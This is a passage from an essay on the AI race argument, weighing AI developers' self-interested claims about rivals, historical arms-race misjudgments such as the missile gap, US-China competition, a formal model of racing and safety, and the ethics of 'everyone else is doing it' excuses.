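In the table, the developer's denial has a much larger effect than her assertion. When she says her rivals would slow down if she did, our confidence in the replacement premise falls from 50% to 33%. We expected her to assert the premise whatever the facts were, so we learn much less from her assertion than from her denial.

Barron gives an example from anthropology. If feminist anthropologists have a political interest in discovering that women once ruled some societies, their failure to find evidence of this is especially persuasive.

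A statement against interest isn't automatically stronger evidence than an expert's statement, though. If the disinterested expert in the example had denied the premise, our confidence would have dropped to 20%. A developer's denial is powerful because she would almost never make it if the premise were true. Suppose she would deny the premise only 1% of the time if it were true, and still 10% of the time if it were false. Her denial would then lower our confidence to 9%, while her assertion would still raise it only to 52%.

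The statement also has to be against the speaker's real interest. A company that has fallen behind might want everyone to pause while it catches up, so its chief executive may be serving the company's interest when she says that rivals would respect a pause.

### Choosing which truths to tell

The developer will more often offer evidence than simply assert or deny things, and all of that evidence may be true. But her interests can affect which evidence she shows as well as what she believes, so she still differs from the geologist who lays out his full case.

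An example from Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) shows how much this can matter. A coin lands heads either two thirds of the time or one third of the time, and you think the two equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and tells you, truthfully, that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says that the chance that the coin favors heads could now be almost anything, depending on how she decided which flips to report. Here are the results for three ways of deciding:

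| How she decided what to report | Chance that the coin favors heads |
|---|---|
| She chose those three flips before seeing any results | 89% |
| She names three heads whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| She names every head there was | 6% |

In the last case, the other seven flips must have been tails. An interested party is most likely to behave as in the second row.

Suppose a company truthfully describes three occasions when a rival pressed ahead after another developer delayed a launch. If those were the only three delays, that is fairly strong evidence that delay doesn't slow rivals down. If there were ten delays, and the rival pressed ahead after only those three, then rivals usually did slow down. A reader could check every date in the company's account without discovering this. They would also need to look for delays the company didn't mention.

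Critics can help with the search. Yudkowsky observes that courts assume it is easier to find two biased people than one unbiased person. Either the prosecution or the defense has a motive to bring up each piece of evidence. Likewise, a critic of the AI industry has a motive to find cases where rivals slowed down. But Yudkowsky doubts that this works as well for questions with more than two sides, and a critic can't produce evidence that exists only in a company's files.

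A speaker's selective use of evidence is a poor reason to ignore that evidence altogether. Yudkowsky points out that if an argument annoys you, you probably already know the subject, including the best points on your own side. You then have no reason to think the speaker is hiding more of them, and you still have to account for the facts she presented. Selection calls for more caution when the subject is unfamiliar and you have heard only one side.

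What a well-informed person leaves out can even count against her claim. In an experiment in *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009), 95 students rated James, a fictional applicant for a mathematics degree, before and after reading a reference. When his mathematics teacher wrote only that he was punctual and always did his best to look smart, the students' ratings went down. When a tutor who saw him once a term wrote the same thing, their ratings didn't reliably change. When the teacher first praised his mathematical ability, the remark about punctuality raised the ratings further. The students seem to have reasoned that a teacher who wanted to help James would have mentioned his mathematics if it were any good.

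The assert-or-deny example leaves out a third possibility, that the developer says nothing. Suppose a company whose pause would achieve nothing has a 60% chance of publishing an analysis that shows this, and a company whose pause would help has a 10% chance of publishing such an analysis anyway. Then silence should lower our confidence in the replacement premise from 50% to 31%. But if companies nearly always keep such work secret, and the chances are 5% and 1%, silence should lower it only to 49%. So how much we can infer from Anthropic's failure to estimate the delay a pause would bring depends on whether the company would have published a favorable estimate if it had one.

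In the comments on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky says a listener's confidence should rise with each good point a clever arguer makes, since each one rules out the possibility that he had nothing more to offer. It should then drop sharply when he says "Therefore", because no more points are coming.

### When it is fair to bring up a motive

Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, discuss a conversation about acid rain. Wilma says that reports exaggerate the problem and that fixing it would cost too much. Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton think his remark is useful, especially if Wilma hadn't mentioned her position, although logic textbooks have often treated such attacks on the speaker, called *ad hominem* arguments, as fallacies. Bob's remark gives Wilma the burden of showing that her view has other support,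 which she could do by pointing to an independent agency that investigated and reached the same conclusion.

Bob's remark would become a fallacy if he used it to end the discussion, for instance by saying that nobody from the coal industry could judge the matter fairly. Wilma would then have no way to answer him, whatever the agency had found.

If she had instead said that acid rain was a serious problem, Bob could still have objected by asking why she was helping a coal company to cause it. Krabbe and Walton call this the Houtlosser Dilemma, after Peter Houtlosser, who pointed it out at a summer institute in 1991. AI executives face it too. One who says that the race must go on sounds self-interested, and one who says that it is too dangerous sounds like a hypocrite for taking part. Both complaints are fair as questions. But critics who dismiss the second executive as a hypocrite may be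 throwing away some of their best evidence, because that executive is speaking against her own interest.

Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, lists questions for judging attacks of this kind. One is whether the speaker's argument depends on her credibility. Another is whether the attacker concludes only that her credibility is in doubt, or that what she said is false. Walton applies them to an exchange in which a parent tells her child not to smoke and the child answers, "You smoke yourself." The child has a point if he is questioning her sincerity. But if she has shown him medical evidence and he rejects that too, he is mistaken, because her smoking doesn't change what the evidence shows.

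The setting matters as well. Walton's book *One-Sided Arguments* (1999) treats bias as one-sided advocacy, which is open to criticism only where people are supposed to weigh both sides. Everyone expects a company's lobbyist to argue for the company, so calling her biased adds little. But if the same company presents a published risk assessment as balanced, a reader can properly object if it leaves out the case for a pause.

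Accusations of bias are also easy to use selectively. Barron suggests that they turn a disagreement into a contest between groups, in which our side has commitments and the other side has prejudices. Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) observes that people can switch between trusting those most affected by an issue, because they understand it best, and distrusting them, because they have the most at stake. Most people will probably choose whichever approach favors their own side.

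Both considerations apply to AI developers. When the replacement premise is true, the developer in the table asserts it 95% of the time and the disinterested expert 80%. The developer may well know more about her rivals than the expert does, but her assertion is still much weaker evidence than his, because she would nearly always make it even if the premise were false.

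## Are the factual premises of the AI race true?

Someone who gives an AI developer's word no weight still has to decide whether the developer's claims about rivals are true. Nobody can check yet how the AI race will turn out, but historians can check whether people in earlier arms races were right about their rivals. In two famous cases, capable people were badly wrong, often in good faith.

### The German atomic bomb

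For most of the Second World War, the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, firmly believed they were racing Germany. They had good reasons, as the US Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* explains. Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany began a uranium program before President Roosevelt had heard that an atomic bomb might be possible. In 1940 the German army captured the world's largest heavy water plant, in Norway. That October, German physicists were running experiments comparable to Enrico Fermi's in New York.

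Then the German program faltered. In January 1941 the physicist Walter Bothe miscalculated, which led Germany to rule out graphite for its reactors and left only expensive heavy water. By the end of 1942, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. The Allies didn't know this, so they sent the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, to follow their armies across Europe and find out.

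In November 1944 the Alsos team found documents in Strasbourg that largely answered the question. *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* (Quinn, 2014) quotes the mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, who called them "irrefutable" evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research. The last fears of a German bomb ended in April 1945, when the Allies captured most of Germany's uranium. German physicists were still trying to start a chain reaction like the one Fermi had achieved in December 1942.

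The rivalry premise was true here, if it means only that Germany had a program. The replacement premise was false, since Germany would almost certainly have had no bomb by the end of the war even if the United States had never started. But nobody in Washington could have known that in 1942, and many of the scientists who raised the alarm were recent émigrés from Europe with good reason to fear Hitler. They overestimated how close Germany was to a bomb, and greed doesn't explain that mistake.

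Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the project so that Hitler would not be the only one with a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked. He had also begun to think that if the bomb was taking the Americans this long, the Germans were unlikely to build one first. But he stayed on unhappily, he says in *Joseph Rotblat*, because he couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that they had given up, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

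Other scientists had also come because of Germany, and most of them stayed. The reason they gave Rotblat most often was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers if they said so. (This is one man's recollection, forty years later, and the project's security officers had forbidden him to discuss his reasons for leaving with his colleagues.)

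Critics of AI companies will see a parallel in these Manhattan Project scientists, who said they were there because of a rival but carried on after the rival dropped out. For those driven by curiosity or career, at least, the German threat can't have been the only reason by 1945. It may still have been their real reason in 1942, because people find new reasons to continue work they started for old ones. Their curiosity also had no effect on Germany's uranium supply, and somebody had to go to Strasbourg to find out how much it had.

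### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads. The CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of declassified documents and histories, compares US intelligence agencies' forecasts from the start of 1960 with what the Soviets turned out to have.

| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Air Force forecast | Forecast by the agencies together |
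|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. The United States was ahead by then, and probably had been since 1959.

Self-interest is easy to see in this story. The Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers, and its long-range forecasts were the highest. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, made much lower forecasts. In the next year's estimate, the Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, while the Air Force expected about 200. The CIA, which had no missiles of its own to pay for, gave a figure in between.

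So the agencies' interests fit the order of their forecasts quite well, but they don't explain why all the forecasts were too high. A skeptic who ignored the Air Force and trusted the Army would still have expected about twelve times too many launchers. The agencies had hardly any sources inside the Soviet Union, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was boasting about mass production. British analysts with much the same raw intelligence came closer to the truth, apparently because they started from different assumptions.

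Some of the American reasoning was very poor. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that the CIA reprints, describes how the Air Force had first predicted about 500 long-range Soviet bombers. CIA economists then studied the numbers painted on the bombers' tails. They found planes ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29, and concluded that the factory was building planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. This discredited the bomber forecast. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence then simply changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number 500.

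Satellites settled the matter. The first fully successful one, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, now among the State Department's historical records. They also newly forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, when the true figure was 91. The Air Force dissented and predicted about 250.

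The same photographs did confirm the agencies' earlier estimate that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe.

We can't tell from these two cases how often race claims are false. People remember them because they were false alarms, and errors in the other direction are just as easy to find. For example, American experts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1953 at the earliest, but it came in 1949. To get a base rate, someone would have to collect many race claims without knowing how they turned out, and then check them all. Until then, we can't assume that claims about Chinese AI are a false alarm like the missile gap.

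### Will others build it?

Taken literally, the rivalry premise is easy to establish for any one AI company. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would still be building powerful AI. But developers and politicians usually mean rivalry with China, and the evidence for that is more mixed.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, calls the race between the United States and China a fiction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the core of his argument from the paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the people who promote the stronger versions of this one are nearly all in the West. Many of them stand to gain from it. He thinks there is a real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outperform people at most mental tasks,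 but that it is mainly between American companies.

In an article for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke point out that China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority. They want AI to help the economy move away from low-cost exports, and most of their influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only to promise that China will "explore development paths" toward it.

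How a government uses its computers is better evidence of whether it is racing than its stated plans, because it is harder to hide. Khrushchev exaggerated his missiles, and a government racing in secret could just as easily play down its AI. Transformer reports no concerted move by Beijing to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. Chinese companies also have much less money than American ones. Zhipu AI, one of the best known, has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

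These sources are less independent than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the article in The Wire China, and the Transformer article draws on a paper he wrote with that article's author and others. But other specialists Transformer interviewed, such as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, also say the Chinese government is mainly interested in putting AI to use. As late as October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) wrote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

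The best case that the race is real puts its weight on the word "yet". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, will give whoever has it a decisive economic and military advantage. He expects the Chinese Communist Party to wake up to this. If he is right, what Beijing wants today is a poor guide to what it will do once an American company gets close. (He has since started a hedge fund that invests in chips and data centers, which is a reason to check his argument.)

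Several facts support him. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all say they are pursuing AGI, whatever their government prefers. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves credit Zhipu and DeepSeek with models that matched Western frontier performance in 2024. In late 2026 the best Chinese models that anyone could download were some months behind the best American ones, though a comparison of public models leaves out any that either side hasn't released. If China is months behind without a national push, such a push could make it a formidable competitor.

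Another premise is that coming second would be a disaster. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that AI will give anyone a decisive advantage, mainly because of how technology has developed in China. Some strategists fear that a superintelligence could find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missiles. The political scientist James Fearon argues in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures could defeat such an attack. If so, the loser of the race could still defend itself.

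The meaning of "the race" also shifts. According to Transformer, officials under President Biden worried about which country would reach AGI first. Some of President Trump's advisers don't believe that AGI is near, and for them winning means that the world runs on American chips and software. This is a little like replacing 500 bombers with 500 missiles, except that different people hold the two views, so it's possible that nobody changed their reasons to save a conclusion. The difference matters a great deal for the race argument, because losing sales to a Chinese chip company would be bad for American business but wouldn't justify risking a catastrophe.

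So the rivalry premise is true for an individual company, because it has American competitors, and likely true for China in the limited sense that Chinese companies will keep building more powerful AI. The evidence for an all-out Chinese sprint to superintelligence is much weaker. The US government could stop every American company with one law, so "other American companies will do it" is a reason to pass that law. Developers rely on the stronger claim about China because the law looks dangerous only if there is a foreign rival.

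### How much would one company's withdrawal delay?

The replacement premise, that staying out wouldn't help, is harder to check because no leading developer has dropped out of the race. But we can work out roughly what the delay would depend on if one did.

Suppose, using invented figures, that company A would build a dangerously powerful system in 36 months, company B in 39, and the best Chinese company in 44. If A withdraws and nobody else changes pace, the world gets three extra months. If B withdraws, the world gets none, because A still finishes in 36 months. If the US government stops both, the world gets eight. So the premise is most plausible for a company in the middle of the pack and least plausible for a clear leader, which also has the most influence over how everyone else builds AI.

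If A quit, the others would probably change pace. B could hire A's engineers and win its customers, but it would also have one less competitor to fear and nobody ahead of it to copy. Similarly, in the 1940s American scientists slowed German atomic research by keeping their own work secret, as the physicist Leo Szilard had persuaded them to do. As a result, the Department of Energy notes, the Germans couldn't learn of Bothe's mistake about graphite from the scientific literature.

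This is also why the gap between Chinese and American models is hard to interpret. It shows how fast Chinese companies can move while American ones are ahead and demonstrating what works, but not how fast they would move alone, with fewer advanced chips and less money. If American companies halted, Chinese ones might take far longer than eight months to close the gap, or they might take less time if the halt persuaded Beijing that it could win.

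A three-month delay could be valuable if it allowed researchers to finish testing a method for controlling the system or gave diplomats time to close a deal, but it would achieve little if everybody just waited. A developer who asserts the replacement premise is therefore forecasting both how long the delay would be and how other people would use it.

### A safer company can make a race more dangerous

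Even if rivals will certainly build the technology and the developer is more careful than they are, it doesn't follow that the world is better off with her in the race.

Say that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if her company stays out. If it joins, it has an even chance of leading, and then the risk is 8%. But its presence also makes its rivals hurry, so if one of them leads instead, the risk is 14%. The overall risk if she joins is

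0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 14% = 11%

which is higher than the 10% she started with. Everything she said about her rivals and her own carefulness was true, and she has made things worse. Joining breaks even if the hurried rival's risk is 12%, and lowers the overall risk only if it is less than that. Alternatively, if the hurried rival's risk stays at 14%, she needs better than a two-in-three chance of leading.

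An outside comparison of companies' safety practices would help with only part of this calculation. Inspectors could check how thoroughly each company tests its models and whether anyone has the power to stop a launch. If they ranked her company first, that would support setting the 8% figure below the 10% one, but it wouldn't show how large the gap is. It also wouldn't show how her rivals would respond if she were about to overtake them, and in this example their response determines whether she should join.

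*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of hurry mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When *μ* is large, capability matters much more than cutting corners.

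The teams also care who wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team values a rival's success as much as its own if *e* is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues work out how much safety each team will choose when all of them are doing the best they can against the others. In the simplest case, where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the answer for *n* teams is

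*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams means less safety, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. Here is what their formulas give for two teams and for five when *e* is 0.5.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster if skill matters less (*μ* = 1) | Risk of disaster if skill matters more (*μ* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
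| Nobody's capability | 0% with two teams, 60% with five | 0% with either |
| Only its own | 56% with two teams, 72% with five | 3% with two teams, 1% with five |
| Everyone's | 42% with two teams, 67% with five | 10% with two teams, 22% with five |

Extra teams usually make things worse, often much worse. The exception is in the middle row, where skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams gamble then, and with five teams the strongest is less likely to be weak.

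Enmity (*e*) affects the risk about as much as the number of teams does. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and neither team knowing anything, the risk is zero when *e* is 0.5 and 50% when *e* is 1. People who say that a Chinese victory would be as bad as human extinction are in effect setting *e* to 1. They may be right about such a victory, but in the model that belief makes both sides cut corners on safety.

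When every team knows how far ahead or behind it is, the leader sets its safety level *s* to its lead divided by *e*, up to complete safety. With *e* at 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.5 takes every precaution, and one ahead by only 0.1 accepts an 80% risk of disaster. The model doesn't cover a leader who is mistaken about its lead. But if such a leader acted on its belief, a false alarm like the missile gap would make it give up precautions that its real lead allowed.

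In this simple model, all the teams have the same enmity and follow the same strategy, so none is more scrupulous than the others. A careful developer would most want to include that difference. The model shows how one more competitor can raise the risk, but it can't show that a particular company does. A company that was much safer than its rivals and likely to win could still lower the risk.

When developers who cite China speak of a better outcome, they often mean that a democracy should control the most powerful technology in the world, even if an authoritarian state would build it just as safely. That is a serious consideration, but it counts only if somebody controls the technology. Rendall and colleagues distinguish three dangers of a race: a rival may win it, it may lead to war, and people may lose control of the AI altogether. If people lose control, it will hardly matter which country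 built the AI. A country that hurries to avoid losing the race may make that loss of control more likely.

American politicians also hear that China has little interest in regulating AI or in its risks. The Wire China lists evidence against this. China's State Council has been working toward a general AI law since 2023. In February 2025, leading Chinese experts launched a government-supported counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, which published a framework for cooperating on safety. These commitments don't show how carefully DeepSeek tests a model before releasing it, but someone who claims that Chinese developers are reckless also needs evidence about their tests.

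### Is there really nothing better?

The no-alternative premise is the broad claim that no option would be better than racing. The most discussed alternative is a halt that the United States and China both agree to and can verify.

There is no such agreement, and the two governments were far from a treaty in May 2026, when Transformer mentioned a Wall Street Journal report that they were considering official talks about AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Bessent had just written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

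Verification would be hard. AI can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and even experts measure its capabilities poorly. Satellites couldn't detect a hidden team working on a clever idea for training models. But large training runs need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity in one place or a few, so an agreement to stop them would be easier to check than an agreement to stop all research.

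Inspectors could miss some violations as long as they caught cheating before it produced a dangerous lead. If a secret project needed a year to produce that lead and inspectors would probably notice it within three months, the other side would have nine months to respond. In 1960, counting missile launchers across the whole Soviet Union looked impossible. A little over a year later, the agencies could do it well enough to forecast the number for 1963. That took a new technology, and inspectors of AI projects may not get the technology they need in time.

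The grimmest accounts of the race are good arguments for trying to negotiate a halt. A second article from the Lowy Institute describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. Two governments in that position would both prefer a halt they could trust over a race that might kill everyone. They don't trust each other, but inspections are a way to verify a halt without that trust. A government that thought the technology was safe, or was confident of winning, would have little reason to stop.

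Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see a strong appetite in China for cooperating on AI risks. They may be too optimistic, and China's willingness to attend conferences doesn't mean it is offering to stop building AI. But race talk is making cooperation harder. The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring that the United States was in a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out, and a Chinese participant there remarked that it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese officials could easily use such statements as proof that the United States is racing.

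Other options don't depend on China. California's SB 1047, introduced in 2024, was the first American proposal to require safety tests on powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Testing might have shortened American companies' lead, but a lead of several months leaves time for some tests. Armstrong and colleagues suggest having teams merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims, which would reduce the number of competitors or the enmity between them. American companies could do some of that with one another while still competing with China.

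A developer can fairly reply that treaties take years and that AI may advance faster than that. Even if talks began tomorrow, companies would have to decide what to do in the meantime, and racing might be the best option left to a company whose rivals refused to slow down. But the lack of a treaty today is weak evidence that one is impossible, because the two governments have barely tried to negotiate one. If they tried seriously and failed, developers would have much better grounds for the no-alternative premise than they have now.

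## If rivals would do it anyway, is it permissible?

If the AI developer is right about all the facts, the first four premises of the race argument are true. She still needs the moral premise that she may impose the risk on other people in these circumstances.

In 2008 the philosopher Joseph Heath used Sykes and Matza's theory to explain why seemingly decent businesspeople commit crimes. He pointed out that every neutralization appeals to a consideration that is sometimes a legitimate excuse. Drivers do sometimes lose control of their cars through no fault of their own, and some victims did start the fight. Heath thinks the mistake is applying the excuse to cases it doesn't cover. If he is right, a critic who calls the race argument a neutralization still has to work out which cases the excuse does cover.

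### "We had no choice"

Managers often say that competition left them no choice. Heath objects that this assumes a firm must avoid failure no matter what. A manager who dumps toxic waste because proper disposal would bankrupt her company could have let it go bankrupt. Silver and Garofalo, in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, cite a figure that half of new American businesses don't survive their first five years, and people usually regard this as normal competition, not an emergency. We excuse a bank teller who hands over the money at gunpoint because her life is at stake. An AI executive who leaves the race may lose her company, but she will probably find another job.

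Competition also makes firms replaceable, which seems to remove their causal responsibility. If a competitor would have dumped the same waste, the manager can say that the river would be just as dirty without her. Silver and Garofalo quote Dermot Gleeson, the former chairman of an Irish bank that lent too much to property developers before the 2008 crash. He told the Irish parliament that if his bank had stopped lending, its competitors would have served all its customers within a week, "with glee".

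He was probably right that one bank couldn't have stopped the bubble. But by his own account, refusing to lend would have damaged the bank less than the crash did, so "someone else would have" wasn't a good reason to lend even from the bank's point of view. Being replaceable also doesn't excuse everything, since a hired killer can't excuse a murder by proving that his client had another killer ready.

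### An accurate excuse in cycling

Professional cycling around 2000 is a rare case in which we know that "everyone else is doing it" was close to the truth. In its 2012 case against Lance Armstrong, the US Anti-Doping Agency tied 20 of the 21 podium finishers in the Tour de France from 1999 through 2005 to likely doping. It also linked 36 of the 45 podium finishes from 1996 through 2010 to riders with similar ties to doping.

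Tyler Hamilton, a former teammate of Armstrong's who confessed to doping, wrote in 2012 that he and other riders could have denied cheating and passed a lie-detector test. They knew they were breaking the rules, but it didn't feel like cheating because they knew others were breaking them too. ProSocial World's *Doping to Win* reports similar attitudes from research with elite athletes, many of whom see drugs as a normal part of the game. It also quotes Charlie Francis, who coached the disgraced sprinter Ben Johnson: "It's only cheating if no one else is doing it."

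So the riders' excuse was sincere and very nearly accurate. How much it excuses depends on whom they are talking to.

A rival who also doped has little to complain about. He did the same thing to them, and he knew what kind of race he was in. (Drugs may help some bodies more than others, so a race among dopers can still have a different winner from a race among clean riders.)

A clean rider has a much better complaint. He kept the rule and lost races, and perhaps his living, to people who broke it. He is also a counterexample to "everyone was doing it". Christophe Bassons, a French rider who refused drugs and wrote about doping in a newspaper, dropped out of the 1999 Tour after other riders turned on him. When dopers drive out riders like him, they make the excuse more accurate. *Deciding to Dope*, from Ethics Unwrapped, notes that doping also looks more acceptable as more athletes seem to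 be doing it.

The public has a different complaint, which is that riders told them they were watching an honest race. Other riders' lies don't make that true. Even if the sport would have banned a rider for telling the truth, he could have stopped racing instead of lying.

The philosopher Eric Chwang uses the dopers' situation to argue for banning drugs. Each athlete would most like to be the only one who dopes, but they can't all be. If everyone dopes, they harm their health without gaining an advantage, so each would give up drugs if everyone else did. When such an excuse is accurate, it is therefore a good reason to enforce the rule, and many of the people who use it should welcome enforcement.

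In the AI race, a competing developer is like the rival who doped, and a developer who slowed down for safety and lost customers is like the clean rider. The public is like the cycling fans, except that the worst that could happen to the fans was admiring a rider who had cheated, while unsafe AI could harm the public.

### When others' conduct justifies one's own

The ethicist Ronald Green (1991), in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?*, proposed five conditions for deciding when other people's bad behavior makes it all right to join in. In substance, and with short names added, they are:

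1. Hardship: refraining would do me substantial harm that I can't otherwise avoid.
2. Proportion: my taking part would not itself do others harm that outweighs this.
3. Encouragement: my taking part would not encourage others to behave this way.
4. Futility: my refraining would not lead others to refrain.
5. Rescue: my refraining would unavoidably bring greater harm on other people.

A shopkeeper who opens on Sundays, breaking a law that every other shopkeeper in town ignores, could meet the first four quite easily, but an AI developer has more trouble meeting them.

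The developer might meet the hardship condition if leaving the race would ruin her company. But Silver and Garofalo doubt that business failure is the right kind of harm, at least for individuals in countries with unemployment benefits and other jobs. They think only the firm itself could claim that its survival is at stake, and that this would excuse it only if firms were beings whose survival matters morally. Few philosophers believe they are, even among those who think firms can be responsible for what they do. The developer could reply that she fears a catastrophe caused by her rivals' AI, which would harm her too. But it would harm everybody else as well, so she would be appealing to the rescue condition instead.

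The proportion condition is much harder for her to meet. A company's survival doesn't outweigh a substantial risk to the lives of millions of people, so what she would lose by leaving can't justify the risk.

The replacement premise implies that she meets the futility condition, at least for her present rivals, but none of the first four premises of the race argument implies that she meets the encouragement condition. She has assumed that taking part makes this race turn out better. Green is also concerned with the implicit public rule that people create when they openly allow a kind of behavior. A rule that allows a leading AI company to endanger the world because a rival would do so anyway also allows this for a newcomer that hasn't yet decided whether to compete, and for a biotechnology company that wants to make a dangerous virus before a foreign laboratory does.

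*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers the argument that if an opponent is already racing, most of the danger exists whatever you do, so your racing adds only a little. It replies that nobody is certain to race, and that opponents are substantially less likely to if you refrain. We have assumed that this reply fails for the developer's present rivals, but it may still apply to companies and governments that are still deciding. There is also some experimental evidence that unsafe development by one competitor encourages it in others. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development based partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Players in a laboratory game don't face catastrophic losses, so this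 is at most a hint about real companies.

That leaves the rescue condition, which the comparative premise seems to satisfy. Green calls it the "Judenrat condition", after the Jewish councils that the Germans set up in occupied Europe. Council members often argued that if they didn't cooperate, the Germans would take direct control and Jews would suffer even more. Green thinks the moral logic was valid but the factual claim usually turned out to be tragically wrong. He adds that someone who relies on the rescue condition must still ask what her conduct will encourage others to do.

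De George (1991) finds even these conditions too generous in *Green and Everybody's Doing It*. He observes that children try "everybody's doing it" on their parents without success, and that Abraham, when he asked God to spare Sodom if ten just men lived there, did not suggest that anyone was just for doing what the rest did. These examples are a fair warning about the phrase, but they don't refute the rescue condition, because someone who says "people will die if I refuse" is giving a reason that doesn't depend on how many others are doing the same thing.

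### Excused but still wrong

Heath returned to the subject in 2018 in "But Everyone Else Is Doing It". One of his cases, as Silver and Garofalo describe it, is the American pulp and paper industry around 2009. A regulatory loophole rewarded mills for burning more fossil fuel, and the firms did so to avoid bankruptcy, although this clearly harmed the environment.

Green would call conduct like this justified if it met his conditions, while Heath treats it as excused at most. The difference matters for the race argument because the argument's moral premise is that imposing the risk is permissible. A developer who has only an excuse acts impermissibly, though under pressure. We might not blame her much, but the people she endangers could still demand that she stop.

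Heath also rejects a popular distinction between defensive and offensive rule-breaking. The philosopher Gregory Kavka had argued that a firm may break a rule to avoid losing out to firms that already break it, but not to get ahead of firms that keep it. Heath objects that the difference exists mainly in the mind of the person acting. In practice, he writes, "everyone regards the actions of everyone else as 'offensive' and their own as 'defensive'", and so everyone feels entitled to carry on. An American AI company could sincerely claim to be protecting the free world from China while a Chinese company sincerely claims to be protecting China from American domination.

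Heath's own condition is easier to check from outside. A firm can claim the excuse only if it has lobbied for rules that would have stopped it from acting wrongly. The paper companies, for instance, would have had to press Congress to close the loophole. Silver and Garofalo agree that firms can't plead competition as a reason for not lobbying, because lobbying rarely costs enough to put them at a disadvantage. They also require that the wrongdoing be necessary. The excuse fails if a reasonable management team could have found a less harmful strategy that kept the firm competitive.

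For an AI developer, each shortcut would have to be necessary. Even if she had to stay in the race, she might not have had to skip a particular safety test, and "we had to compete" wouldn't excuse skipping a test that would have taken two days. Lobbying could also have a point, even though we have granted her that no available regulation would do better than racing, because regulation that isn't available today may become available if the companies it would bind ask for it.

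### "It makes no difference whether I do it"

In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover wrote a paper about people who defend bad conduct by saying that it makes no difference whether they do it. One of them is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research. But he says, correctly, that if he refuses the job, an equally good scientist will take it.

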